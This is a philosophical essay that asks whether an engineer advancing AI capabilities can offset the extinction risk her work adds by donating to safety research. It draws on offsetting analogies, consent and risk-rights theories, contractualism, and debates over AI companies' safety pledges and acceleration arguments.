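Deigan's rule depends on what Meg contributes to any harm, but Barry and Cullity consider people's prospects, and on their view Meg imposes no more risk than Peg. Meg puts toxin in at one place and takes it out at another, so she may well change who gets cancer, but Peg's oars also move the toxin around. Both women are like the person who shakes the bag of a hundred numbered balls. Shaking the bag has a 99 percent chance of changing who suffers, but it makes nobody's prospects worse.

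This claim is only about risk. Barry and Cullity accept that something else might be wrong with Meg's trip, such as joining in with people whose pollution does harm.

### Offsets that don't count

Greg makes the same trip as Meg but runs his extractor in a different river. The two rivers together hold no more toxin than before, but the people on the first river are in more danger. It is hard to see how he could justify that to them by pointing to the toxin he removed from the second.

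In another case, the people downstream pool their money and hire a boater to remove 100 units. The boater removes them, then goes out on the river and puts 100 units back. Nobody would accept the removal as an offset, because the boater already owed it to the people who paid for it.

The most disputed case involves a neighbour called Ned, who plans to go boating without an extractor. Another boater pays him to stay at home and goes out instead. The river ends up just as toxic as if Ned had gone, but Barry and Cullity think the other boater acts wrongly. They call removing toxin "offsetting by sequestering" and stopping someone else from adding it "offsetting by forestalling". They think forestalling generally does not count in a boater's favour.

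Each judgment depends on a baseline:

| What the boater does, besides adding 100 units | Baseline | Risk added, compared with that baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 100 units from the same river | Standard: the boater does neither | None |
| Removes 100 units from another river | Standard: the boater does neither | One expected death on the first river |
| Removes 100 units under a paid agreement | Moralized: the boater only keeps the agreement | One expected death |
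| Pays Ned to stay at home | Attributional: neither of them goes boating | One expected death |

A set of acts is permissible only if it doesn't impose excessive risk relative to any of these baselines. Premise N3 uses only the Standard Baseline, so Ned's case is a counterexample to it if Barry and Cullity are right. The boater had no duty to pay Ned and could have stayed at home, which would have left the river no cleaner. The hired boater's case isn't a counterexample, because N3 applies only when it is permissible to do neither act, and the hired boater had to extract.

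### Is every offsetter like Greg?

In *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, Stefánsson argues that people who emit carbon and pay for trees resemble Greg because, as John and colleagues said of Nikita's trees, the people a Sunday drive harms are probably not the people the trees help. Stefánsson adds that each victim had a right not to be harmed.

Stefánsson allows an exception. If your neighbour is about to drive the same loop as you in a similar car, you could pay him to stay at home, and any harm you prevented might be the same harm your own drive would have caused. But this is what the boater does with Ned, so the offset that best meets Stefánsson's standard is one that Barry and Cullity reject.

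Barry and Cullity reply that Stefánsson's claim is ambiguous. Someone will probably suffer a harm that they would have escaped if the driver had neither driven nor planted trees. But when the driver acts, no one's chance of being harmed goes up. Pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing changes the timing of many drivers' journeys, and so probably changes who has an accident years later, yet it isn't reckless. Stefánsson and Willners criticized the lottery example further. Barry and Cullity (2025) answered in *Another Shake of the Bag* that their critics had mistaken the example's point, which is only that changing who suffers differs from worsening anyone's prospect.

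This seems right as an account of recklessness, but it doesn't show that only prospects matter, a claim some philosophers deny. In any case, Stefánsson's objection has little force against the engineer, because she endangers and protects the same people. On the Standard Baseline, she is like Meg would be with a better extractor, one that removed 150 units for every 100 Meg added.

Mintz-Woo describes a moderate view on which moving harm from some people to others can be justified if it leaves less harm overall. The engineer meets this condition, since her work and donations together lead to 40 fewer expected deaths, while Meg only breaks even. But Mintz-Woo allows that there may be constraints on how people may reduce harm, and also thinks that refraining is the natural default for anyone who believes that doing harm is worse than allowing it. So this view doesn't help the engineer if the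 case against her was already sound.

Stefánsson also concludes that people who emit have more reason to give to a malaria charity than to offset. Offsetting an average American's lifetime emissions might cost $6,000, and the same money would probably save one or two lives if given to the charity. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) replies that offsetting can be the better choice if it fulfills even some of the emitter's duties to particular people. Barry and Cullity agree that doing more good elsewhere with the money doesn't justify leaving a serious risk in place. If they are right, the engineer shouldn't switch from AI safety to malaria nets just because nets save more lives per dollar.

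### What she owes already

An AI company is like the hired boater when it takes credit for safety work it already had to do. If the law requires it to test a model before release, the tests can't make up for danger it adds in some other way. Fixing a flaw can't make up for that danger either if the company had already promised its customers to fix it.

Voluntary pledges are harder to classify. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. A pledge that a company makes on its own, in a policy it expects to revise, is weaker than an agreement that people have paid for. But if the public tolerated the company's work partly because of the pledge, the company was at least partly obliged to keep it, and a pause would have been a poor candidate for an offset.

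The engineer may also owe some of her donations. Suppose anyone with her income ought to give enough to avert 40 expected deaths, whatever their job. On the Moralized Baseline those 40 don't count, which leaves 80 to offset the 80 her work adds, so she just passes. If people with her income ought to give enough to avert 60, she falls 20 short. On a view of giving as demanding as Woollard's, she could easily fail.

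Hill uses this kind of duty to argue against the whole theory, with the example of a gun that has a switch for dissolving bullets other people have fired. Someone who wants to see how the gun works fires it recklessly beside a crowd, and leaves the switch on long enough to save one person for each person the shots kill. If flipping the switch is so easy that the shooter was morally required to do it anyway, then the shooter fails the Moralized Baseline, but so does Meg, who also only needs to flip a switch. If neither of them was required to do it, then under the theory there is nothing wrong with the risk the shooter imposes.

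That is a real problem for Barry and Cullity's judgment about Meg, but the problem depends on the switch requiring almost no sacrifice. The engineer's donations cost her a lot of money, so she can't be obliged to make all of them merely because they are easy to make.

### Removing danger or stopping a rival

Funding research that finds and removes dangerous behaviour in models already in use resembles Meg's extractor, which removes toxin already in the water. Funding defences such as vaccines, or repairs to hospital software, is more like putting a filter on the town's water supply, since these protect people from danger whoever created it. But paying a rival company not to train a model, or lobbying for a law that would stop the company from training it, looks like paying Ned.

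Much safety research aims instead to make future models less dangerous when other companies build them. One of Berkey's examples of forestalling is paying for cleaner cooking stoves so that other people release less gas. A better method for aligning future models works in much the same way. If Hubinger is right that existing models pose little risk, there is little toxin in the river yet, and most of what safety donors pay for is more like providing cleaner stoves than running the extractor.

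This would be very bad for the engineer. Suppose she averts 120 expected deaths, 30 by removing existing danger and 90 by making other people's future models safer. If she gets no credit for the 90, she adds 80 expected deaths and removes only 30.

The distinction between sequestering and forestalling seems unlikely to matter this much. People downstream have no obvious reason to care whether a donor removes 100 units from the river or gives the other boaters filters that keep 100 units out of it.

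### Eleven hundred units

Berkey presses this kind of objection with numbers. The river already holds 1,000 units, enough for ten expected deaths. A boater is about to add 100, and so is Ned. The boater can remove toxin at $1 a unit, and Ned will stay at home for $50. Here are three ways to go boating:

| What the boater pays for | Cost | Toxin in the river afterwards | Barry and Cullity's verdict |
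|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 100 units | $100 | 1,100 | Permissible |
| Ned's staying at home | $50 | 1,100 | Wrong |
| Ned's staying at home and removing 50 units | $100 | 1,050 | Wrong |

In the first row, Ned still goes out, and the extractor removes as much as one of the two boats adds. In the last row, only one boat goes out, and the extractor removes half of what it adds. The people downstream would much prefer the last row, since it means 0.5 fewer expected deaths without burdening the boater more. But the Attributional Baseline compares the last row's 1,050 units with the 1,000 there would have been if neither boat had gone out, so it forbids this option and permits the first.

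Barry and Cullity could answer that the boater is responsible for the extra 50 units but not for Ned's toxin. Moral constraints often forbid the option with the best results, but they usually protect someone who would lose out, like the man on the road in Rescue II. Here, everyone the baseline is supposed to protect would gain if the boater ignored it.

Berkey still thinks there is something wrong with paying Ned $50 and doing nothing more, because Ned's plan is itself wrong and the boater uses it to get a cheaper day on the river. Berkey therefore proposes that people who impose a risk must spend at least as much on offsetting as removing the whole risk would cost. They should divide that money between removing and forestalling in whatever way protects people best. The boater must therefore spend $100, and should divide it as in the last row.

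This rule is more favorable to safety donors than Barry and Cullity's, because it gives credit for research on future models and even for slowing down rivals. But Berkey thinks that if extractors didn't exist, nobody could permissibly go boating, even by paying Ned to stay at home. Some dangers from AI may have no equivalent of an extractor, since nobody yet knows how to make a system reliably safe if it is far more capable than people. Under this rule, an engineer whose work adds that kind of danger couldn't make that work permissible by persuading a rival to slow down.

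The rule also makes offsetting more expensive. Carbon offsets are cheap partly because few people buy them. According to Stefánsson, $18 is enough to offset a return flight between London and Stockholm. If everyone offset their emissions, they would soon use up the cheapest projects. Berkey argues that people who offset shouldn't profit from others' failure to do so, and must therefore spend what removal would cost if everyone did their share.

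Safety donations may look cheap for the same reason. Suppose the engineer can now avert one expected death for $1,000, and she gives $120,000 to avert 120, or 1.5 for each of the 80 she causes. The price is low because other people who accelerate capabilities don't pay to offset the risk. If they all did, they would fund the best projects first, and averting a death might cost $5,000. On Berkey's rule she would owe at least $400,000 to offset the 80 deaths, so her $120,000 would fall short.

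The extra money has to be spent on protecting the endangered people, so it matters to them even if they care only about how safe they are, not how much she pays. At today's price, $400,000 would avert 400 expected deaths.

### Offsets that arrive late

Even a large enough offset may come too late for some people. Barry and Cullity concede that because carbon offsetting is usually delayed, people who live earlier face more risk and people who live later face less. That would make the offsetter similar to Greg.

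Barry and Cullity reply that the effect is tiny. John Broome estimated that one person's lifetime emissions take about six months of life in total from the people they affect. Suppose someone emits for 75 years, and each offset takes effect a year late on average. The gas would otherwise stay in the air for more than 1,000 years, so a one-year delay leaves about a thousandth of the harm, or roughly four hours of life. By comparison, they calculate that 50 years of driving in the United States takes about 80 hours of life from pedestrians under 20 alone.

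AI risk probably isn't spread over 1,000 years. Suppose the danger from the engineer's work is spread evenly over the next ten years, at 8 expected deaths a year. She donates to research that has no effect for two years and then averts 15 expected deaths a year for the remaining eight. She still adds 80 expected deaths in total and averts 120. But she adds 16 before her donations avert any, and the number averted doesn't match the number added until more than four years into the ten.

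This delay matters to anyone who would die of something else before the engineer's donations offset the risk she adds. At the current death rate, that is more than 250 million people. Someone with a terminal illness and a year to live would bear only the added risk, even if the engineer's donations reduce the total risk over the decade. So she worsens some people's prospects and improves others', as Greg does.

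The engineer can avoid this delay by donating first. Stefánsson imagines a very conscientious baby who offsets a lifetime of emissions in advance and goes for a Sunday drive 20 years later. If the engineer's donations start to reduce the danger before her work adds to it, nobody has to wait for protection. Donating later from the salary she earns by doing the work is much harder to defend, because the donations can't help anyone if the catastrophe comes first.

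### Someone else would build it

People who work at AI companies often say that if they stopped, someone less careful would build the same systems. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it dropped its commitment to pause. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

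Suppose the river has only one mooring, and whoever takes it keeps everyone else off the water. A careful boater with a cleaner engine takes it before Ned can and releases 60 units of pollution. Ned would have released 100, so the people downstream are better off than if the careful boater had stayed at home. On the Attributional Baseline, the careful boater still adds 60 units, because the comparison is with an empty river.

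That verdict seems too strict if taking the mooring was the only way to keep Ned off the water. Berkey notes that one person's wrongful plans can give others permission to do what would normally be wrong, as when someone uses force against an attacker to save the victim. But the victim's interests justify the force, not the defender's. To be justified, the careful boater would likewise have to go out for the sake of the people downstream, and would have no excuse if blocking the mooring without going out would work as well.

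But the AI industry has more than one mooring. When a careful company enters, its rivals keep building, so the river may get 160 units of pollution instead of 100. The defence then has to be that the careful company's presence leads the others to release at least 60 fewer units than they otherwise would.

Joe Carlsmith, who posed the case of Maria and Wilfred, defends something like this. In 2025 he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its AI system, Claude. He thinks that the technology such companies are building has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, that no private company should be able to impose that risk on everyone, and that nobody has an adequate plan for avoiding it. He also thinks that benefits such as better medicine don't currently justify building superintelligence, and that the only viable justification is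 that someone else might build it anyway.

Carlsmith nevertheless expects Anthropic to do more good than harm. A leading company can study the most capable models and publish what it learns, set an example for the industry, and support regulation. He thinks this outweighs the company's part in speeding up the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. The industry looks worse to him without Anthropic, but he adds that one has to consider what its staff would do instead. He is also wary of relying on the company to do good things that would badly damage its business.

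These doubts are reasonable, and the defence depends on whether they are correct. Carlsmith's position is easier to defend than the company's, because he took a job there hoping to make its AI safer. He is more like someone who joins a boat's crew to look after the extractor than like the person at the wheel. He says that whether Anthropic does good overall needn't decide whether he should work there.

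Others think the company is deceiving itself or the public. In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The moral philosophers who signed include Peter Railton, Niko Kolodny, R. Jay Wallace and Jeff McMahan, whose firefighter case concerns removing a barrier. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, says that people who want AI built as fast as possible also signed.

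The charge of racing is the most directly relevant to the defence. Someone who takes Ned's place leaves the number of boats unchanged, but someone who races Ned to the river may get both boats there sooner. Constantin reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, also warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Every company has an interest in believing that it is more careful than all its rivals, which can be true of at most one of them.

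But the statement says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company. It doesn't claim that people would be safer if Anthropic stopped and its rivals carried on. A few weeks earlier, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he writes that Anthropic's safety culture is relatively strong but probably still inadequate.

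Much of this dispute is about the baseline. Anthropic compares a world where it keeps building with one where it stops and others don't. Its critics compare its conduct with what a safe developer would do, regardless of its rivals. Anthropic's comparison is the right one for deciding whether pausing alone would help, but it can't show that the race is acceptable. If Meg and Ned each go boating because the other will, each may be right about the other, but the river still gets 200 units of pollution. Promising to stop if the other stops would fit their reasoning better than simply going out. Carlsmith supports enforceable limits on everyone, but he doubts that Anthropic's example would stop rivals who intend to continue anyway.

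Anthropic's argument also has a gap. The same policy describes a scenario in which pausing alone would make the world less safe, and says that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic kept that sentence in a later version. Such a forecast may be a good reason not to promise a pause in all circumstances, but it is a weaker reason to keep accelerating now.

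The engineer can't use the defence to reduce her 80 expected deaths, because that figure includes only deaths from catastrophes that would not have happened without her. If someone else would have invented her method a week later, her figure would have been smaller from the start.

A colleague might have a better case. Suppose his work adds 80 expected deaths, but the careless person who would otherwise have his job would add 90. By taking the job, he reduces expected deaths by 10, even though he is responsible for all 80 under the Attributional Baseline. If he took it for that reason and had no safer way to keep the careless candidate out, it seems too harsh to condemn him. If he took it for the salary, he is using the other candidate's carelessness the way Berkey's boater uses Ned's.

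## Billions of people who did not agree to the risk

Barry and Cullity's baselines are ways to calculate how much danger a person adds. Someone exposed to that danger could accept all of the calculations and still object that they never agreed to the risk. Suppose a nurse, out of curiosity, gives a sleeping patient an untested drug that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing him. She also gives him a vaccine he would not otherwise have had, which lowers his chance of dying by 1.5 in 1,000. He is safer than if she had stayed at home, but she has still wronged him by giving him the drug without his consent.

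Many people have a similar complaint about AI. Hubinger, who works at a company that builds it, puts the chance that it kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and hardly any of the people who would die have agreed to let the company take that chance. Against the engineer, the objection goes like this:

R1. Each person has a claim that others not put them at serious risk of death without their consent.

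R2. The engineer's work puts everyone at such a risk, and almost nobody has consented.

R3. The claim is about what she does to them, so she can't satisfy it by reducing other dangers they face.

R4. So her donations don't answer the claim.

A claim belongs to a particular person, who can give it up. If the patient had agreed to try the drug, the nurse might have done nothing wrong. The arithmetic in the earlier sections does not account for consent, since the engineer's work adds 80 expected deaths whether or not anyone agrees to it.

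The word "serious" makes R2 hard to defend. The engineer adds only a 1 in 100 million risk to each person. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, so the average person runs the same risk of dying in traffic roughly every 35 minutes. If Hubinger is right, the AI industry as a whole imposes a risk about 10 million times as large, which is clearly serious. The objection is therefore much stronger against the industry than against any one employee.

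### A right against risk

Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself violates them. If any risk did, most ordinary acts would violate rights, but any cut-off above zero seems arbitrary. So Nozick considered when others may prohibit a risky act and when they must permit it provided the agent compensates anyone who gets hurt. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, quotes Nozick's definition of full compensation, which leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had not happened.

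Nozick argues that compensation is not enough to make every risk permissible. One of his reasons is that people would dread having their arms broken even if they knew they would be compensated. Another is that someone who only has to compensate keeps all the profit, whereas someone who has to ask first might have to share it.

A catastrophe that kills everyone would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, so the engineer would have to pay in advance. If people value their lives at $10 million each, she would owe each person 10 cents for a 1 in 100 million chance of death, or $800 million in total. Even that wouldn't amount to consent, because some people would refuse the money. Her donations are also a kind of advance compensation, given as safety instead of cash, but she alone decides how much is enough.

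Nozick also thought that people who ban a risky activity to protect themselves must sometimes compensate those the ban disadvantages, such as a person with epilepsy who is no longer allowed to drive. The engineer has a weaker case for compensation because she could find other work.

Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that people have a general claim against risk, as opposed to harm. Lighting a gas stove to make coffee puts the neighbours at a tiny risk of a fatal explosion, and most people think that is fine, even though it would be wrong to kill a neighbour for a cup of coffee. In one of Thomson's examples, from *The Realm of Rights* (1990), a man comes home and flips a light switch, as he does every evening, and a freak series of events burns his neighbour. Thomson thinks he infringes the neighbour's claim, though nobody could blame him. On this view, the engineer almost certainly infringes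 no one's claim, but if her method causes the catastrophe, she infringes the claims of 8 billion people. She can't use this to decide what to do, because she would find out whether she had infringed their claims only when it was too late.

In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek argues that putting people at risk can wrong them even if the harm never happens, because it limits their autonomy by taking away safe options. If a man hides traps on some of the paths through a wood, a walker who never steps on a trap has still lost some of her safe routes. AI would be an extreme case, because no option is safe from a catastrophe that kills everyone.

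But if the engineer sets two traps and clears three that other people set, walkers have more safe paths than before, so the loss of safe options doesn't support R3 on its own. Quinn's idea that people must have a say over their own bodies supports it better, because a person can lose that say while becoming safer, as the sleeping patient does.

### What people could reasonably reject

Under contractualism, whether an act is wrong depends on what people could reasonably refuse, rather than on what they actually agreed to. According to T. M. Scanlon, who developed the theory, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and their objections can't be added together. In Endörfer's example, someone could kill Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort. Bob's objection to dying is stronger than any single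 person's objection to being uncomfortable, so killing him is wrong, however many others would benefit.

Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defends the ex ante version, in which each person's objection depends on their prospects when the agent acts. Frick imagines a million children who will die of a virus without a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Doctors who used the second vaccine could expect about 1,000 children to die, but Frick thinks they may use it because it gives every child better prospects. On the ex post version, the objection belongs to whoever will end up harmed, even if nobody can identify them yet. Dying is worse than having a paralysed leg,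 so the doctors would have to use the first vaccine.

Under the ex ante version, the engineer may do the work without donating anything. Each person can object that her work shortens their life by about 13 seconds on average, while she can object that a ban would deprive her of a career. The 8 billion small objections don't add up, so hers is the strongest. But 80 expected deaths seem far too many to accept for the sake of one person's career.

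A contractualist can reply that principles apply to everyone. If all AI engineers may do such work, each person might face a 10 percent chance of dying instead of 1 in 100 million. Someone with 40 years left would then lose 4 years on average, which gives them a stronger objection than any employee has to changing jobs. People might accept a principle that let engineers add danger only if they removed more than they added. But if every engineer followed it, the industry would add no danger on balance. The engineer can't use that principle to defend an industry in which hardly anyone follows it.

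Endörfer criticises the ex ante version for a different reason. Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. He is one of ten million people who each have a 1 in a million chance of severe injury from falling debris, and he loses an arm. If $500,000 would make up for such an injury, the airlines could pay that much to everyone they injure, or they could pay all ten million people 50 cents each in advance and give the injured nothing more. Before anyone is injured, both schemes are worth 50 cents to each person, so an ex ante contractualist has no reason to insist on the first. But it would be callous to tell Jeb that the 50 cents he already received was his compensation for losing an arm.

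The engineer's donations resemble the 50 cents. They improve everyone's prospects, but they help no one if her method causes the catastrophe. Unlike the airlines, she can't offer to pay the victims afterwards.

Endörfer prefers the ex post version, under which people may usually impose risks if they compensate the victims. Nothing can compensate a person for dying, so this version generally forbids activities that are almost certain to kill someone. It makes an exception when more people would die without the activity. For example, ambulances may speed if speeding kills one person but driving slowly would let two die. The engineer's 80 and 120 look similar, but ambulances have to speed to save those patients, while she could donate without doing the work.

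Catastrophic risk also exposes a gap in the ex post version. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when at least one person is almost certain to suffer it. In simple cases, this means that each of *n* people faces a chance of about 1 in *n*. The engineer's 1 in 100 million is 80 times the 1 in 8 billion that this gives for the world's population, and if each person's risk were independent, someone would almost certainly die. But everyone dies together or not at all, so the chance that her work kills anybody is still 1 in 100 million. For harms that are less than almost certain, Endörfer allows that contractualists might discount by improbability, though contractualists disagree about how. The strict rule therefore applies to a flight path that is sure to kill one farmer but not to a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Anyone who wants to use this theory against AI companies needs a method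 of discounting that avoids this result.

### The mercenary's vest

John and colleagues have a more basic objection to judging people by the prospects they leave others with. In their example, Carolina is a mercenary whom a repressive government has sent to kill civilians. Her colleagues are shooting at a crowd huddled beside a wall. She fires several rounds almost straight up, knowing they will come down about 30 seconds later and hit several people. Then she realizes that killing civilians for money is appalling, and she throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. Someone will put it on, but she doesn't know who. As far as she can tell, the vest lowers each person's chance of dying by at least as much as her bullets raise it.

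So nobody's prospects are worse than if Carolina had done neither, but she still acts wrongly. John and colleagues add that this would be just as true if the crowd had ten billion people and the bullets took a complicated route to their victims, as carbon emissions do.

Carolina's intention to hit people makes the original case worse, but it can't be the reason that throwing the vest fails to put things right. Suppose she instead fires into the air to celebrate a colleague's birthday, knowing that the bullets will come down on the crowd. She no longer intends to hit anyone, yet throwing the vest still doesn't make the shots permissible. So the engineer can't reject the comparison with Carolina just by saying that she would be horrified if her own work hurt anyone.

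It matters more that an AI catastrophe would spare nobody. John and colleagues object that ex ante theories let a benefit to one person, such as whoever picks up the vest, make up for a harm to someone else. But if humanity went extinct, nobody would have died to keep someone else safe.

That difference is real, and it answers the objection as John and colleagues put it, but it doesn't absolve the engineer. The nurse wrongs the sleeping patient even though he gets both the drug and the vaccine. Someone who saves a person from an assassin and then plays Russian roulette on that person wrongs them too. Each case puts only one person at risk, so the complaint can't be about unfairness between people.

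Frick has a condition that covers all these cases. When someone acts in stages, each stage must be justifiable to everyone at the time, even if the plan as a whole improves their prospects. Carolina's shots fail this condition. They would also fail if she threw the vest first, because the crowd would already be safer and the shots would only add danger. So the order in which the engineer works and donates doesn't help her either. This supports R3 but leaves open whether her work is justifiable at its own stage, which depends on how much risk people may impose without asking.

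### Driving to the supermarket

If people needed consent to put others at any risk, nobody could drive. One answer is that people must accept some danger from each other to live together. Drivers follow shared rules, and most pedestrians gain from the roads too, as passengers or as patients who need an ambulance. A right against risk might then cover only dangers that go beyond such an arrangement. The engineer's share of the danger is tiny compared with the danger of the roads, but a driver couldn't defend a trip as ordinary if traffic as a whole had a 10 percent chance of killing everybody.

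MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, think the problem extends even to everyday acts. Someone who drives to the supermarket for milk may delay a few other people by a moment. Small changes in people's days affect when some of them conceive, which changes which sperm fertilises the egg and so which child is born. They estimate that an act has probably changed who is born if it slightly changes a total of 700,000 days across people's lives. The new person will drive, have children and delay other people in turn. Over the centuries, the trip will lead to many fatal accidents that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and it will prevent many others.

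To test whether lives saved and lives lost cancel out, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a sealed box containing a pair of enchanted dice. Anyone who shakes the box gets $1. A roll below the average saves a life, and any other roll kills someone. Shaking the box seems wrong, at least for anyone who thinks doing harm is harder to justify than doing good. But buying milk is much the same, except that the person gets milk instead of a dollar. So people who believe in a constraint against doing harm should apparently do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen find this absurd and take it as a reason to doubt the usual constraint.

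They argue that the shopper can't ignore effects just because nobody can foresee them, since there is no fixed probability below which a harm stops mattering. Suppose a button has a chance of killing one person that is just small enough to ignore. If the person about to press it learns that it would instead kill a million people with the same probability, they need to reconsider. For the same reason, the engineer can't dismiss a 1 in 100 million chance as too small to consider when it threatens 8 billion people.

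A better defence of the shopper is that the trip doesn't worsen anyone's prospects, because its distant effects are as likely to help any particular person as to hurt them. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this defence because of a case from Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose AI will keep it from braking for a pedestrian whenever running that person over would save more patients on board. Each resident is as likely as any other to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the town to use it.

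This case is less damaging than it looks. Using the ambulance would be much easier to defend if every resident had agreed to it in advance, so perhaps the problem is that they didn't consent. The ambulance also drives over someone directly in front of it, while the shopper has no idea who will die or how. One can therefore say that an act needs nobody's consent if, by itself, it worsens nobody's prospects and doesn't involve knowingly running down a particular person. Buying milk passes this test as far as its distant effects go, and the shared rules and benefits of the roads can justify the ordinary danger to pedestrians. The engineer's work fails the test because it raises everyone's chance of dying, and she needs a second act to lower it again.

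MacAskill and Mogensen suggest instead that acting is permissible when people are trying to improve the very long-term future, for example by making human extinction less likely, because the possible benefits are then as far-reaching as the possible harms. This would permit the engineer's donations but not her work. It would also rule out almost everything else people do, and MacAskill and Mogensen admit that this makes morality extremely demanding.

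### Deaths from delay

The people at risk may also have a lot to gain. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends acceleration largely because he expects it to bring faster medical progress and greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because without superintelligence everyone alive will die of something anyway.

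The 97 percent threshold in his simplest model comes from comparing life expectancy with and without superintelligence. Without it, people could expect to live 40 more years. With it, if all goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they live about 1,400 more years. Even with a 97 percent chance that everyone dies at once, the average is 3 percent of 1,400, or 42 years, which is slightly more than 40.

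Small changes in timing could then matter a great deal. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 118 people die every minute. Suppose superintelligence goes well and prevents nearly all of these deaths from the moment it arrives. If the engineer's work brings its arrival forward by one minute, the work saves about 118 people, more than the 80 deaths it adds in expectation.

This is a much better defence than her donations, because the benefit comes from the risky work itself. Nobody can have the earlier cures without the earlier AI, so the defence meets the necessity requirement, which her donations couldn't. If the defence succeeds, her work was permissible before she gave anything, so her donations had nothing to offset.

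But whether saving 118 people justifies the risk depends on how deaths from delay compare with deaths from AI. If the engineer takes another job and the cures arrive a minute later, diseases will kill those 118 people, and she will at most have allowed them to die. If her method causes the catastrophe, she will have done harm. Suppose a death she causes counts for twice as much as one she allows. The 80 expected deaths from her method then count as 160, and saving 118 people isn't enough. Getting the cures two minutes sooner would save 236 people, which would be enough unless some harms can't be justified by any number of lives saved.

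Readers argued about this distinction in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper. One wrote that pausing AI would cause grave harm to billions of people by delaying medical progress. Another replied that delayed progress is a forgone benefit, not a grave harm. The first answered that a cancer patient would feel harmed by anyone who stepped in to stop a cure from being developed in time.

The two readers seem to have different people in mind. A government that bans AI research prevents others from finding a cure, while an engineer who resigns does not. The government is rather like the jumper's enemy in McMahan's case, who might hold back the firefighters bringing the net, and that looks like killing the jumper. But if the net could fall on the crowd and kill everyone, someone might hold the firefighters back to protect the crowd. So a ban that delays cures is harder to justify than a resignation,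 though a large enough danger could still justify it.

Another reader pointed out that the arithmetic behind the 97 percent figure also seems to favour killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years, which most people would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that the simple model estimates only the effect on life expectancy and doesn't determine which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the outcomes are equally good or bad.

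This is a version of the distinction between doing and allowing harm, and it may help a government that decides not to interfere with AI companies. It doesn't help the engineer, because she is producing the progress rather than allowing it to continue. She can't treat deaths from delay as harm she would cause by resigning while treating deaths from AI as harm she merely allows.

Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's analysis, which compares launching superintelligence to surgery, leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom answered that a patient would make the final decision about surgery, and that one can study the consequences of a launch without settling who should decide on it. He also says in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The engineer therefore can't use it to show that people would accept the risk.

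People may care about more than how long they live. One reader recalculated the best launch date on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect future generations. With a 20 percent risk at the start and safety improving by 10 percent a year, life expectancy is highest, at 1,120 years, if the launch is 8 months away. If people give up a tenth of that, they can wait 11 years for AI to become safer and still expect to live 1,008 years. People with the same medical interests could therefore reasonably want very different launch dates, so someone has to ask them which they prefer.

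### Who could agree for everyone?

Haggstrom considers the reply that people are confused about what they really want, so others may hurry towards superintelligence on their behalf. He calls this a kind of paternalism and insists on informed consent. But getting consent from every person on Earth is impossible in practice, and requiring it would give each person a veto. Healthy people might forbid a launch while dying people forbid a delay. This deadlock disappears if delay only allows people to die, because nobody needs the consent of the sick to refrain from a dangerous rescue. So anyone who demands consent for building AI but not for waiting relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

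Hypothetical consent is easier to get than actual consent, but it can replace actual consent only when people can't be asked. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient who would surely have agreed, but not on one who is awake and refuses. Most of the people whom AI endangers could be asked, so hypothetical consent does not justify imposing the risk on them.

Their answers would also depend on the options they were given. If the engineer offered either to work and donate or to do neither, a sensible person might choose the first because it slightly improves the odds of survival. But the same person would prefer that she donate without doing the work, if that were also an option. The engineer can't claim people's consent if she left out the option they would have chosen.

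In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI, signed it. Requiring public support resembles requiring consent, though a large majority could still accept the risk for everyone else. A donation to AI safety might help meet the safety condition, but it does nothing to meet the requirement for public support.

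The institute also published a survey of 2,000 American adults that month. About 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for restrictions, so its choice of questions deserves some caution, and answering a survey isn't the same as voting. But the results make it very hard to presume that Americans have consented.

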